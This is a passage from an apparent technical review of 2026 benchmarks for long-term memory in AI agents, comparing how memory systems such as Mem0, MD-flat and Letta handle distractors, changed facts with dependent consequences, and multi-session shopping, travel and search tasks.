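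Part of the 42-point gap on UTILMEM probably comes from the filter, as Qing and colleagues acknowledge. The filter keeps questions whose answers lose useful detail when sessions are removed, and systems lose detail when they compress. The scoring also favors detail, because a shorter plan loses marks for completeness even if everything in it is right. UTILMEM therefore measures how well a system preserves detail for requests that need a lot of it, and its ranking may not hold for other uses of memory.

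Mem0's 1.7% on company reports corresponds to an average of about 1.2 out of 10, close to the 1 that the rubric reserves for refusals and completely wrong answers. Lost detail alone should not push scores this low, since it should make answers thin rather than worthless.

Two failures that Qing and colleagues traced through the logs suggest that irrelevant memories also caused errors. In one, a student asked for a summary of their AI coursework, which included a dataset on kidney disease and a regression exercise about slime. Mem0 returned memories of a distractor about creative writing, and the model replied that the student had written a short story called *Equation of a Slime*, whose hero has kidney disease. In the other, a user asked how to manage cash after overpaying for a car. Mem0 returned memories about cash in a board game similar to Monopoly, and the model declined to give real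 financial advice.

In both cases the system retrieved material from the wrong sessions. Mem0 may never have stored the right facts, or it may have stored them but ranked the distractors higher. An extracted fact, such as a plan to keep 30–40% of game cash in reserve, also lacks most of the surrounding conversation, which would have made its subject obvious.

The result may not apply to current versions of Mem0 either. On its project page, Mem0 reports 94.4% on LongMemEval for the algorithm it introduced in April 2026, up from 67.8% for the old one. The new score comes from its paid platform, which has features the open-source version lacks. Qing and colleagues do not say which version they tested.

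### When retrieval finds most of the evidence

Finding more of the evidence sessions improved the answers in every domain, but many answers remained poor even when retrieval went well. In cases where plain retrieval found at least 80% of the evidence sessions, Qing and colleagues report average scores ranging from 6.4 out of 10 for mental health to 7.9 for finance. Of these answers, 53% in mental health and 29% in company reports still showed a clear loss.

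The 80% threshold is strict for most mental health questions. At least half of the questions in this domain have four or fewer evidence sessions, and they reach the threshold only if retrieval finds every session, since even three out of four is 75%. However, if the system retrieves individual turns, a session could count as found when only one of its turns is retrieved, even if other useful details in it are missed.

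About 62% of plain retrieval's answers to mental health questions showed a clear loss. Among questions whose evidence was retrieved well, that share is only nine points lower. For company reports, the same restriction lowers the share from about 53% to 29%. Missing sessions therefore seem to explain much of the loss on company reports but little of it on mental health questions.

Qing and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the answering model, which has to combine the sessions, ignore distractors and write a coherent response. If they are right, UTILMEM differs sharply from LoCoMo, where Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 was about 93% accurate when retrieval covered all the listed evidence. Yuan and colleagues attributed wrong answers on only 4–8% of LoCoMo questions to poor use of relevant memories.

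A long answer has many more chances to leave something out or get it wrong. But the scoring may exaggerate the contrast. One task is to write a paragraph that a patient could use to open a first therapy session, and two good writers would emphasise different things. The rubric allows facts that appear in the evidence but not in the reference, yet a judge may still prefer answers that select the same facts as the reference. This should matter more for mental health than for company reports, where most questions name specific figures and events.

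### Adding distractors when all the evidence is present

To measure the effect of distractors separately, Qing and colleagues gave the answering model every evidence session mixed in random order with up to 40 distractor sessions. They ran the test once with distractors written to resemble the evidence and once with unrelated sessions from other domains. The first three numeric columns show the percentage of the reference score that each model kept. The last column shows how many similar distractors it took for the model to lose a quarter of that score.

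| Answering model | 10 unrelated | 10 similar | 40 similar | Similar distractors to lose a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 66.8 | 48.2 | 47.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.6 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 71.3 | 63.1 | 57.2 | 2.2 |

The first few distractors cause most of the drop in score. Adding about two similar sessions lowered each model's score by a quarter, while going from 10 to 40 lowered Qwen3-30B's by less than one point. Larger models did better at every stage but declined in much the same way.

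Even two distractors make up 40% of the context when there are three evidence sessions, and 25% when there are six.

The size of the first drop also depends on a questionable starting point. For the condition without distractors, Qing and colleagues had a judge model lightly reword the reference answer, because a new answer from the model would have nearly reproduced it. This fixes the starting score near 100. Once they add a distractor, the model writes a new answer, which may organise or emphasise things differently even if the distractor did no harm. Some of the early loss could therefore be ordinary variation between two acceptable answers. Giving the model the same clean evidence in a different order would show how much of the loss comes from this variation.

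In long contexts, the amount of extra text seems to do nearly as much harm as its similarity to the evidence. With 40 unrelated sessions, all three models kept only about 57–60% of the reference score, which for the two larger models is at most about four points better than with 40 similar ones. Qing and colleagues conclude that similarity matters more than length. It clearly makes a difference with ten distractors, but the results with 40 unrelated sessions are another reason for caution.

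An experiment with short answers supports the general pattern without relying on a reference essay. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models a fixed-length prompt containing one passage with the answer and filled the rest with harmless text. They then replaced a growing share of that text with passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B with 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of replacements caused 58% of the total performance loss on one set of questions, compared with the 10% expected if every replacement did equal harm.

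Gao and colleagues explain this by the way attention works. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among everything in its prompt, so passages compete for it. Suppose an on-topic distractor attracts r times as much attention as a piece of filler. If a share p of the filler becomes on-topic distractors in a long prompt, attention to the right passage falls to approximately this fraction of its original level:

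1 / (1 + p(r − 1))

With r = 33, replacing 10% of the filler with distractors leaves 1/4.2, or 24%, of the original attention. Replacing all of it leaves 3%. The first tenth of the distractors removes 76% of the attention, and the rest remove only another 21%. By the same reasoning, removing half of the distractors from a crowded prompt helps very little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering brought a large recovery only when it removed nearly all the distractors.

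The distractors that come with a larger retrieval limit can therefore cancel out the benefit of finding more evidence. Qwen3-235B kept 56.0% of the reference score when it had all the evidence and 40 similar distractors. It kept about 59% with plain retrieval, which missed some evidence but passed on less of the history. Qing and colleagues did not test the model on the full history of 60 to 70 sessions, but these figures suggest that it would do no better with the full history than with plain retrieval.

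## MEME and RECON: working out what a changed fact implies for others

The facts behind a UTILMEM request stay true once the user has stated them. In real use, facts change, and one change can make others out of date without anyone saying so, as in the earlier example of the user whose office moves away from the garage where they park. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice such consequences across separate sessions. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests longer chains of dependent facts, but in long case files rather than sessions.

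### How MEME defines the right answer

In one of MEME's examples, a user says they will switch their medication to Thrynexol if they develop high blood pressure. In a later session, they report that they now have it. When they then ask which medication they take, the right answer is Thrynexol, although no session mentions that they have started taking it. The agent has to combine the rule from one session with the change from another. No session contradicts the old medication, so an agent that only looks for conflicting statements, like those in SubtleMemory, will find nothing wrong. The drug's name and other names in the benchmark are invented, so a model can't answer from its training.

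Sometimes the user says that one fact depends on another but gives no new value for the first when the second changes. Suppose they say that their commute takes 40 minutes and that this depends on where they live. If they later move, the old figure is no longer reliable and the history contains no new one, so the agent should answer that it doesn't know.

Jung and colleagues represent the facts as a graph, with an arrow from each fact to the facts that depend on it. Let p be a fact that changes, p* its new value, and v a fact that depends on p. The right answer for v is

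- v* = φ_v(p*) if the user has stated a rule φ_v for v
- v* = ⊥, meaning "uncertain", if the user has stated no rule

The same definition covers chains, in which r determines v₁ and v₁ determines v₂, so v₁* = φ₁(r*) and v₂* = φ₂(v₁*). In one episode, a user with tendinitis says that if their health condition changes, their exercise routine will become yoga twice a week, and that if their routine changes, they will work out at Crysthene Pool. Once the tendinitis has healed, the agent should infer the new routine and, from that, the new workout location.

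### The episodes and the six tasks

Jung and colleagues drew two such graphs by hand. One, about a user's personal life, has 39 facts and 34 dependencies, and the other, about a software project, has 51 facts and 27 dependencies. They made 50 episodes from each. For each episode, they picked one fact to change, then added some facts that depend on it, directly or through one other fact, and some that don't. GPT-4o then turned the facts into conversations by writing both the user's and the assistant's messages, but the rules were inserted word for word from templates.

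Each episode has five evidence sessions. The first four introduce the facts and rules, and the fifth reports the change. The history also includes 15 to 18 distractor sessions, which Jung and colleagues call filler. These bring it to about 35,000 tokens, less than a third the length of a LongMemEval-S history.

The questions fall into six tasks:

- Exact Recall asks for a long piece of text word for word, such as an error log.
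- Aggregation asks for three related facts from separate sessions, such as the user's hobby, sport and club.
- Tracking asks for every value that one fact has had, in order.
- Deletion tests whether the agent stops reporting a fact after the user asks it to remove that fact.
- Cascade asks for the new value that follows from a rule.
- Absence tests whether the agent recognises that an old value has become uncertain.

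An agent that always replied "I don't know" would do very well on Absence. To prevent this, in the last three tasks Jung and colleagues also ask the question before the change, and give credit only if both answers are right. In a test with 128,000 tokens of filler, this requirement lowered the Absence score of a simple embedding search from 63% to about 12%.

The current version of MEME has 684 questions. It omits ten Absence questions from the original release because their sessions stated a replacement value, so "uncertain" was the wrong answer.

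### Near-zero scores on both dependency tasks

Jung and colleagues tested six memory systems. Two retrieve original text, BM25 by keyword search and the other by embedding search. Mem0 stores extracted facts, and Graphiti stores facts as a graph with dates. In the other two, a language model keeps notes in files. MD-flat uses a single text file, and Karpathy Wiki compiles daily logs into articles. GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions and did any other language-model work inside the systems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, as reported in the current version of the paper.

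| System | Exact Recall | Aggregation | Tracking | Deletion | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100 | 5 | 16 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 96 | 33 | 46 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 67 | 35 | 43 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| Graphiti | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| MD-flat | 94 | 45 | 77 | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| Karpathy Wiki | 11 | 18 | 27 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of the six | 62 | 23 | 35 | 17 | 3 | 2 |
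| Full history in the prompt | 100 | 27 | 69 | 45 | 3 | 3 |
| Relevant facts only | 100 | 47 | 98 | 62 | 74 | 37 |

The systems average 23% on Aggregation, 3% on Cascade and 2% on Absence. (Jung and colleagues reported 1.4% for Absence in an earlier abstract.) The last row shows GPT-4.1-mini's scores when it receives only the facts it needs. Even then, it answers fewer than half of the Aggregation questions, so part of that task's difficulty is unrelated to memory. On Cascade, it scores 74% with the facts alone but 3% with the full history, which also contains them.

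Two features of the test probably lower the Cascade scores. The standard prompt tells the model to reply with only the value, so a model that doesn't think before answering has no chance to work through a rule. The judge also rejects any answer that gives both the old and new values or uses the future tense. Someone with a new diagnosis may not have started the new drug yet, so "you were going to switch to Thrynexol" would be a sensible reply, but the judge is instructed to mark it wrong.

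The benchmark is also easier than real life in that its users spell out their dependencies. Jung and colleagues reworded 20 episodes so that users mentioned only what a fact currently depended on, without adding that the fact would change. The memory systems' scores stayed near zero. When models were given only the relevant facts, GPT-4.1-mini's score on Absence fell from 37% to 4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 64% to 20%.

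### Remedies that did little

Jung and colleagues traced one Cascade question through all six systems. The right answer had changed from Hyunwoo Nam to James Lee, but every system answered Hyunwoo Nam. In four of them the change never reached the answering model. Graphiti's search, for instance, returned the rule and the old name but ranked the change too low. With Mem0 and the embedding search, the model received both the rule and the change and still gave the old name.

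Cascade scores stayed between 0% and 2% even when Jung and colleagues retrieved more items, which might help if the change ranks too low. They raised the number of items from 5 to 40 for BM25, the embedding search and Mem0, on 40 episodes with Claude Sonnet 4 as the answering model. Absence scores peaked at 20 items, at 22% for BM25 and 24% for the embedding search, while Mem0 never exceeded 4%.

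This experiment is less informative about Cascade than it looks. With 20 retrieved items, BM25 and the embedding search got the question wrong even before the change in about four fifths of cases, so no later answer could earn credit. In only 22 failures had they answered correctly before the change. The retrieved text contained both the rule and the change in ten of these, and lacked the change in the other 12. The split was the same with 40 items, which is odd, because 40 chunks of up to 4,096 tokens should cover almost an entire episode.

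Better prompts helped with other tasks but not with dependencies. Jung and colleagues used an optimiser that adds instructions to a system's prompts and keeps those that raise its score. For MD-flat, it added instructions to record dependencies when storing facts and to follow them when retrieving. Over five runs on ten test episodes, MD-flat's overall score rose from 27% to 52%, and its Tracking score from 30% to 92%. Its Cascade score fell from 7% to 2% and its Absence score from 3% to 0%, but these differences are small enough to be noise.

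Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Sonnet 4 as the answering model left the average Cascade score at 2%, though it raised Absence scores from zero to between 12% and 16% for BM25 and the embedding search. Removing all the filler didn't help much either, as MD-flat, Mem0 and the embedding search scored between 0% and 14% on both tasks with no filler, with 32,000 tokens of it and with 128,000.

### Writing the consequence down when the change arrives

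The largest improvement came from using a stronger model to decide what the memory system stores. Jung and colleagues tried four models in this role on 20 episodes, with Sonnet 4 always answering the questions. These are the results for MD-flat, which keeps its notes in a single file.

| Model keeping the file | Exact Recall | Tracking | Cascade | Absence | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
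| GPT-4.1-mini | 95 | 70 | 0 | 8 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 28 | $0.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 25 | 13 | 12 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 20 | 32 | 60 | $1.52 |

Opus 4.7 did better because it worked out the consequences of a change as soon as the user reported it. In the tendinitis episode, it first recorded each rule as a separate line labelled "Contingency". When the user reported that the tendinitis had healed, the model looked for the contingencies that applied and wrote down the results, including "exercise routine now yoga 2x/week at Crysthene Pool". This line closely resembles a later question about where the user exercises, so retrieval can find it easily, and the answering model only has to repeat it.

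Opus handled changes without a rule differently. When a software team moved to a new hosting platform, Opus deleted the settings that depended on the old platform and left a note to ask the team for the new ones. The answering model then found no value and said so, which is the right answer on Absence.

Using Opus made almost no difference in Mem0 and Graphiti, which still scored between 0% and 4% on the two tasks. Both break conversations into short facts, and Jung and colleagues found that this strips out the conditional wording. A capable model therefore helps only if the memory system preserves the rule.

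GPT-5's 28% on Absence is mostly accidental. The agent tended to shorten its notes file with each write, and in one episode it replaced 4,440 characters with 236. This deleted the user's commute, so the agent said it didn't know how the user commuted, and the judge marked this as correct. Asking the question before the change doesn't catch this error, because the agent could still answer correctly then.

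Opus's approach costs about 23 times as much as using GPT-4.1-mini, although the figure in the earlier abstract was about 70. Opus also reworded and reorganised the notes, which lowered Exact Recall from 95% to 60% and Tracking from 70% to 20%.

The scores are imprecise. Judging from the percentages, Opus answered 10 of 31 Cascade questions and 15 of 25 Absence questions correctly. When Jung and colleagues repeated the test three times with Sonnet 4.6 answering, the averages were 38% on Cascade and 43% on Absence. MD-flat with Opus still had the best score on both tasks.

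### Working it out when the question arrives

A memory system can also store the rule and the change as they are and let the answering model combine them. The standard prompt discourages this by asking only for the value. On 20 episodes, Jung and colleagues replaced it with a prompt that tells the model to identify any dependency rules, check whether the source has changed, and then state the current value. GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions, using the same retrieved text as before for every system except Karpathy Wiki.

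| System | Cascade, standard prompt | Cascade, step by step | Absence, standard prompt | Absence, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 3 | 34 | 0 | 42 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 38 |
| BM25 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 12 |
| Graphiti | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 |
| MD-flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Karpathy Wiki | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The embedding search and Mem0, the two systems that had delivered the change to the answering model in the traced example, improved most on Absence. MD-flat gained nothing, because its retrieval step tends to leave the change out and no prompt can make up for that. Jung and colleagues treat the prompt as a diagnostic tool rather than a practical fix, since it tells the model how to solve exactly these questions. The prompt also lowered BM25's Exact Recall from 100% to 55%.

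Newer models can do much of this reasoning when they have the right text. In October 2026, Bao, Zhang and colleagues ran MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and, for comparison, the older GPT-4o-mini (*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*). They tested eight memory systems, the full history, and an oracle setting that supplied only the relevant evidence, in date order.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini, Cascade | GPT-4o-mini, Absence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Cascade | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Absence |
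|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from a memory system (range of eight) | 1–7 | 8–12 | 3–9 | 11–20 |
| Full history | 4 | 9 | 48 | 24 |
| Relevant evidence only | 2 | 36 | 82 | 92 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answers 82% of Cascade questions correctly from the evidence alone and 48% from the full history, compared with 4% for GPT-4o-mini from the full history. A better answering model can therefore help a great deal, although the swap to Sonnet 4 suggested otherwise. It hardly helps when a memory system chooses the text. The percentages imply that Bao and colleagues used 130 Absence questions, ten more than the current version of MEME has, so they probably included the ten with wrong reference answers. If so, DeepSeek's 92% on Absence questions is close to the highest score a perfect reader could get.

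The memory systems do so badly partly because they retrieve values without the facts that connect them. Bao and colleagues had a language model check the text retrieved for Cascade and Tracking questions. Their own system, RAW-RAG, which searches the original text, retrieved the values in the answer for 91% of these questions. It retrieved the complete path, including the rule and the change, or the order of events, for only 56%. For MemOS the figures were 88% and 21%.

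Even a complete path was rarely enough for a correct answer. RAW-RAG retrieved one for about 149 of the 264 questions. At most 100 of those were Tracking questions, so at least 49 of the 164 Cascade questions had a complete path. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RAW-RAG answered only six of the 164 correctly. The checking model may have counted some incomplete paths as complete, or the other excerpts may have made the answering model less accurate.

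Genies' *When Memory Spans Months* reports that, on a different benchmark, only Claude Fable 5 scored above zero on multi-step reasoning over changing memories. This suggests that the difficulty persists with models released in mid-2026.

### Storing the dependencies themselves

Opus improvised its contingency notes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, make this kind of record part of the memory system. Their design, StateGraph, stores facts, plans and pending actions together with the dependencies between them. Suppose a user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent notes that a review at 3 p.m. is possible and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight on Friday afternoon. StateGraph responds in four steps:

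1. It marks the facts that the new message contradicts directly, in this case that the user is free.
2. It collects other facts that might depend on these, using clues such as a shared event or the word "because".
3. It asks a language model whether each of these facts would still hold if the first one were no longer true. The model classes the dependency as strict, weak or absent.
4. It follows the strict dependencies and withdraws each fact it reaches, unless other evidence still supports that fact. It marks weakly dependent facts as uncertain.

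The system therefore withdraws the note that a review is possible and sends the scheduling back for replanning. The fourth step's check for other evidence matters because the system can also withdraw too much. When Wang and colleagues made the system withdraw every fact it reached, the share of facts it wrongly withdrew rose from 5% to 25%.

They tested StateGraph on 50 cases they wrote themselves, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model throughout. The table shows F1 scores for withdrawing the right facts, which fall when a system withdraws too many or too few. The columns show how many steps separate the original change from its furthest consequence.

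| Memory system | One step | Two steps | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 30.8 |
| Full history in the prompt | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| Mem0 with StateGraph's method added | 73.4 | 62.1 | 51.0 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |

Every system does worse on longer chains, but StateGraph loses only about eight points, while Mem0 loses 34. This is weak evidence, since only ten cases have three or more steps and Wang and colleagues did not record how many times they ran each test. StateGraph's strong performance on long chains is also surprising, because its second step finds only 62.5% of the true dependencies. If it missed dependencies at random, it would find all three links of a chain only about 24% of the time. Wang and colleagues point out that some dependencies lead to facts that remain valid, so missing those does not lower the F1 score.

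*MemDerive* (2026), another benchmark, also provides evidence for storing dependencies. The memory systems it tested updated 82.4% of answers when a new record stated the change, but only 41.1% when the change followed from a dependency. The systems could often give a missing intermediate fact when asked for it directly, and building the final answer from these replies recovered up to 30 points of accuracy. An agent could do the same when a question arrives, by first querying its memory for the facts the answer depends on.

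### RECON: longer chains in case files

MEME can't show whether longer chains are harder, because the memory systems it tests average 3% on Cascade whether the chain has one step or two. RECON has chains of up to ten steps, but each of its histories is a single document, not a series of sessions. Each document resembles the records of a criminal, medical or financial investigation, with about 800 dated entries covering 30 days. There is no user, and nothing clears the model's context between entries. RECON therefore provides only indirect evidence about cross-session reasoning, although the memory systems it tests store the entries in small pieces, much as they would store chats.

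Moharir and colleagues built 24 of these files, each with 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. For each file, a program first created a graph of events, evidence and conclusions, and computed the answers from it. Language models then wrote the entries in ordinary prose. Moharir and colleagues removed the questions that models could guess without the file, which left 1,414.

One of RECON's six tasks, Cascade Propagation, requires an agent to work out which conclusions fail when a piece of evidence turns out to be unreliable. In a murder case, a detective smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug. The agent should reject the fingerprint match but keep the finding of cyanide in the mug, because smudging does not affect a chemical test.

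The four memory systems did better on this task than the models that read the entire file. They scored between 0.49 and 0.71 on a scale that deducts points for wrong choices, while the best full-context model scored 0.36. The opposite happened on MEME with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One likely reason is that a RECON question names the event that caused the change, so a search for the mug finds the right entries, whereas a MEME question about the user's medication doesn't mention their blood pressure.

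Another task, Chain Reconstruction, tests how chain length affects accuracy. The agent has to find the steps that connect an early observation to a final conclusion and put them in order. One chain starts with a suspect swiping into a library and ends ten steps later with a confession. To separate reasoning from searching, Moharir and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the true dependency graph in place of the prose. Accuracy was 100% on chains of three or four steps and 50% on chains of ten, although it did not fall steadily in between. Models reading the prose scored between 0% and 16% at every length, and retrieval and memory systems scored between 0% and 9%.

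If a model got each step right 93% of the time, independently, it would complete about 50% of ten-step chains and 75% to 80% of three- and four-step chains. The actual fall from short to long chains is steeper, so each step may also be harder in longer chains. But there were only 336 chain questions before filtering, spread over eight lengths, and the order of events is sometimes debatable. In the library example, the reference answer puts a camera sighting at 7:15 p.m. before a phone disconnection that began at 7:00 p.m.

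### When all the evidence is there

Retrieval was necessary in RECON but far from sufficient. The systems that search the original text retrieved every needed entry for 782 questions and answered 20.6% of these correctly, compared with 1.3% of the questions for which they missed an entry. Moharir and colleagues then gave the same models cleaner versions of that evidence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

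| What the model received | Retrieval systems (782 questions) | Memory systems (722 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the system retrieved | 20.6 | 16.7 |
| Only the needed entries, as prose | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Only the needed entries, as structured data | 56.8 | 55.0 |

Removing the other retrieved material raises accuracy by 15 to 18 points, and replacing the prose with structured data adds about 20 more. The models still fail on more than 40% of the questions. Some of these failures are refusals. The prompt let models decline to answer, and the retrieval systems did so on almost half of all questions. Partly correct answers also get no credit.

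People found the questions hard too. Moharir and colleagues gave engineering students 60 questions, each with a short packet of relevant and misleading entries. Three students attempted each question, and their majority answer was right 63.3% of the time. With the same packets, GPT-5.1 scored 46.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 41.7%. A review of the 22 questions the students missed found that three were ambiguous and none had a wrong reference answer, so flaws in the questions explain few of the errors.

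Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best full-context accuracy on RECON, at 22.4%. That model and GPT-5.1 both date from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

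## MemoryArena: tasks in which later actions depend on earlier sessions

In all the benchmarks covered so far, the agent gets a question or request that refers to the past. An agent that carries out tasks may get no such cue. For example, a user might tell it to buy a wall mount a week after it bought them a soundbar, without mentioning the soundbar. The agent has to realise that the earlier purchase limits its choice, find out which soundbar it bought, and pick a mount that fits. If it forgets, it will still buy a mount, and nothing in the shop will indicate that it chose the wrong one.

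He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced MemoryArena in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*. The benchmark has 701 tasks, each split into subtasks that the agent carries out in separate sessions. A task has about seven subtasks and takes an average of 57 actions, such as searches, clicks and purchases. The history consists of the agent's own actions and their results.

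### The four kinds of task

- **Bundled shopping** (150 tasks): The agent buys six related products in a simulated web shop, one per session. Each session offers five products. Two of them clash with an earlier purchase, and an instruction such as "buy the highest-rated" picks out one of the other three. All six purchases must be right.
- **Group travel planning** (270 tasks): The agent starts with one person's finished itinerary and adds five to eight more travellers, one per session. A traveller may ask to join someone else's dinner, or want a hotel with a higher rating than another traveller's. Every plan must be right.
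- **Progressive search** (221 tasks): The agent looks for a person or thing that meets a list of conditions, and each session adds a condition. The last session asks the full question, and only that answer counts towards success.
- **Formal reasoning** (40 tasks in mathematics and 20 in physics): Experts split the argument of a research paper into 2 to 16 steps, one per session, with later steps building on earlier results. Again, only the last answer counts.

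One shopping task begins with these three sessions:

1. The agent buys a 1080p LED television.
2. It buys a Sony soundbar that the shop describes as "compact".
3. It has to buy a wall mount. The instructions say that "compact" goes with articulating mounts, which swing out on an arm, and not with low-profile ones. They also say that "Dolby Atmos" goes with low-profile mounts. They don't say which soundbar the agent bought.

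With the full history in its prompt, GPT-5-mini found the compact soundbar and bought an articulating mount. With BM25 keyword search, the retrieved text included the pairing rules but not the second purchase, and the same model bought a low-profile mount, failing the task with three purchases still to make.

The instructions give the agent more help than a real user would. They state that each product must suit the earlier ones and include the pairing rules. Travellers also name the person whose plans they want to match. MemoryArena is therefore a better test of whether an agent can apply what happened in earlier sessions than of whether it notices that those sessions matter.

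### Success rates

He et al. compared full-context reading with five memory systems that extract or reorganise information and four systems that retrieve stored text. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved completely for eight of these setups. The agent was GPT-5-mini unless the first column names another model.

| Setup | Shopping | Travel | Search | Mathematics | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
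| Full history, GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| Full history, Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 0 | 7 | 17 | 60 | 19 |
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 45 | 16 |
| Letta | 0 | 0 | 16 | 11 | 45 | 14 |
| Mem0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 18 | 25 | 13 |
| BM25 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 18 | 40 | 17 |
| Embedding search | 0 | 0 | 23 | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| GraphRAG | 0 | 0 | 4 | 23 | 60 | 17 |

No setup averaged above 20%, and none completed any travel tasks. Memory systems helped most with search, which has the longest transcripts, averaging about 122,000 tokens. In shopping, only agents with the full history completed any bundles.

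The zeros for travel partly reflect the strict scoring. In a later test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history met 89% of the travellers' individual constraints, but only 20% of its plans were entirely right. If each plan had an independent 20% chance of being right, the agent would get five in a row right about 0.03% of the time. The partial scores are more informative here. With Letta in place of the full history, the same model met only 15% of the constraints, so Letta must have left out much of the information the model could have used.

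The physics results come from only 20 tasks, so each task counts for five percentage points. In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran parts of the benchmark with GPT-5-mini and their own commercial system, MemoryLake. MemoryLake solved 12 physics tasks, full-context reading solved nine, and Mem0 solved six, but they caution that the confidence intervals overlap. In mathematics, full-context reading solved 5 of 40 tasks (12.5%), well below the 21% that He and colleagues report for apparently the same model.

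### Success as sessions accumulate

Success falls for every system as the number of earlier subtasks grows. In the travel tasks, He and colleagues also sorted the constraints by how many links connect them to the starting itinerary. With the full history in the prompt, the agent met 48% of constraints with no links and 29%, 21%, 18% and 15% of those with one, two, three and four. Each rate covers only cases where the agent had met the earlier constraints in the chain, so the chance of meeting all five in a row is the product of the rates, less than 0.1%.

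Failed retrieval cannot explain this drop, because nothing was missing from the prompt. But later sessions also have longer prompts and more travellers to keep track of, so the dependencies may not be the only cause.

Chen and Paracha (2026), in *Leto*, compared their memory system, Leto, with an agent without memory at each step. This is a better measure because it accounts for some steps being harder than others. In shopping, Leto raised success by 1.3 points at the first purchase and 7.3 points at the sixth. In search, its advantage grew from zero at the first question to about 14 points at the eighth. The agent has nothing to remember at the first purchase, so the 1.3 points are probably chance. We would expect the advantage to grow like this if later steps depend on earlier sessions.

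### High recall scores and low task scores

He et al. present MemoryArena as evidence that agents with near-perfect scores on benchmarks such as LoCoMo can fail when they have to act on what they remember. The best LoCoMo scores in 2026 were around 90%, but they came from different combinations of model and memory system than those tested on MemoryArena. Chen and Paracha ran the same memory systems on both benchmarks, so their results allow a closer comparison. All figures are percentages, and "progress" is the average share of subtasks completed.

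| Memory | LoCoMo, correct answers | MemoryArena, tasks solved | MemoryArena, progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 10.6 | 23.4 |
| Full history | 74.4 | 14.8 | 30.3 |
| Embedding search | 74.6 | 16.2 | 29.6 |
| Leto | 71.8 | 18.3 | 32.0 |
| Mem0 | 67.9 | 14.8 | 27.0 |
| Hindsight | 65.1 | 11.5 | 26.4 |
| Letta | 51.4 | 18.0 | 31.2 |
| Zep | 41.4 | 10.8 | 25.1 |

LoCoMo scores predict MemoryArena performance poorly. Hindsight scores 14 points higher than Letta on LoCoMo, but its share of MemoryArena tasks solved is more than six points lower. The agents used GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo and GPT-5-mini on MemoryArena, so the absolute scores are not directly comparable.

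The first row weakens the claim that low scores on MemoryArena are due to poor memory. On LoCoMo, an agent without memory gets almost nothing right, and embedding search adds 70 points. On MemoryArena, the best system scores fewer than eight points above an agent without memory. Either the memory systems are failing badly or many of the tasks depend on memory less than they seem to.

Some results support the second explanation. Without memory, the agent gave the right final answer in 30% of physics tasks and 15% of mathematics tasks, presumably by working out the earlier results again. In search, it solved 8.1% of tasks without memory and only 3.2% with the full history. The last search question repeats all the conditions, so an agent can start over, and a long record of failed searches may hinder it more than it helps.

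In shopping, the agent without memory made 44% of the purchases correctly. Three of the five products on offer are compatible with the earlier purchases, so an agent can often choose correctly without remembering them. If compatibility is unrelated to price and rating, an agent that ignored the past but always picked the highest-rated or cheapest product would get 60% of its later purchases right. It would complete about 8% of bundles (0.6⁵), not far below the 12% that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved with the full history.

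Memory can also make the agent worse. Compared with no memory, 7.8% of purchases changed from wrong to right with Mem0, and 11.6% changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes are variation between runs, but there is no sign that Mem0 helped with shopping overall.

### Failures that have little to do with memory

An agent can fail a task even when it has a complete record of every earlier session. In one shopping task, GPT-5-mini had to find the cheapest suitable gel cream. It opened the first option and bought it for $19.99. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked the other options and found one for $13.45. All three models had the full history, so buying without comparing options probably explains much of the difference between GPT-5-mini's score of 1% and the other models' 12%.

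Sometimes an agent's memory works but carries a mistake into later sessions. One search task began by asking for a person who took their first degree and their postgraduate degrees at different universities. Many people fit that description, and the agent answered Barack Obama. Later sessions added conditions about a scientific paper, one of whose authors had won an award related to geobiology. The agent still gave Obama as its final answer, with 95% confidence.

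The software can cause failures too. In the rerun by Zhan and colleagues, Mem0 at first solved none of 20 search tasks, because its service rejects any item longer than 100,000 tokens and some transcripts exceeded that. When the researchers cut the transcripts to fit, Mem0 solved three.

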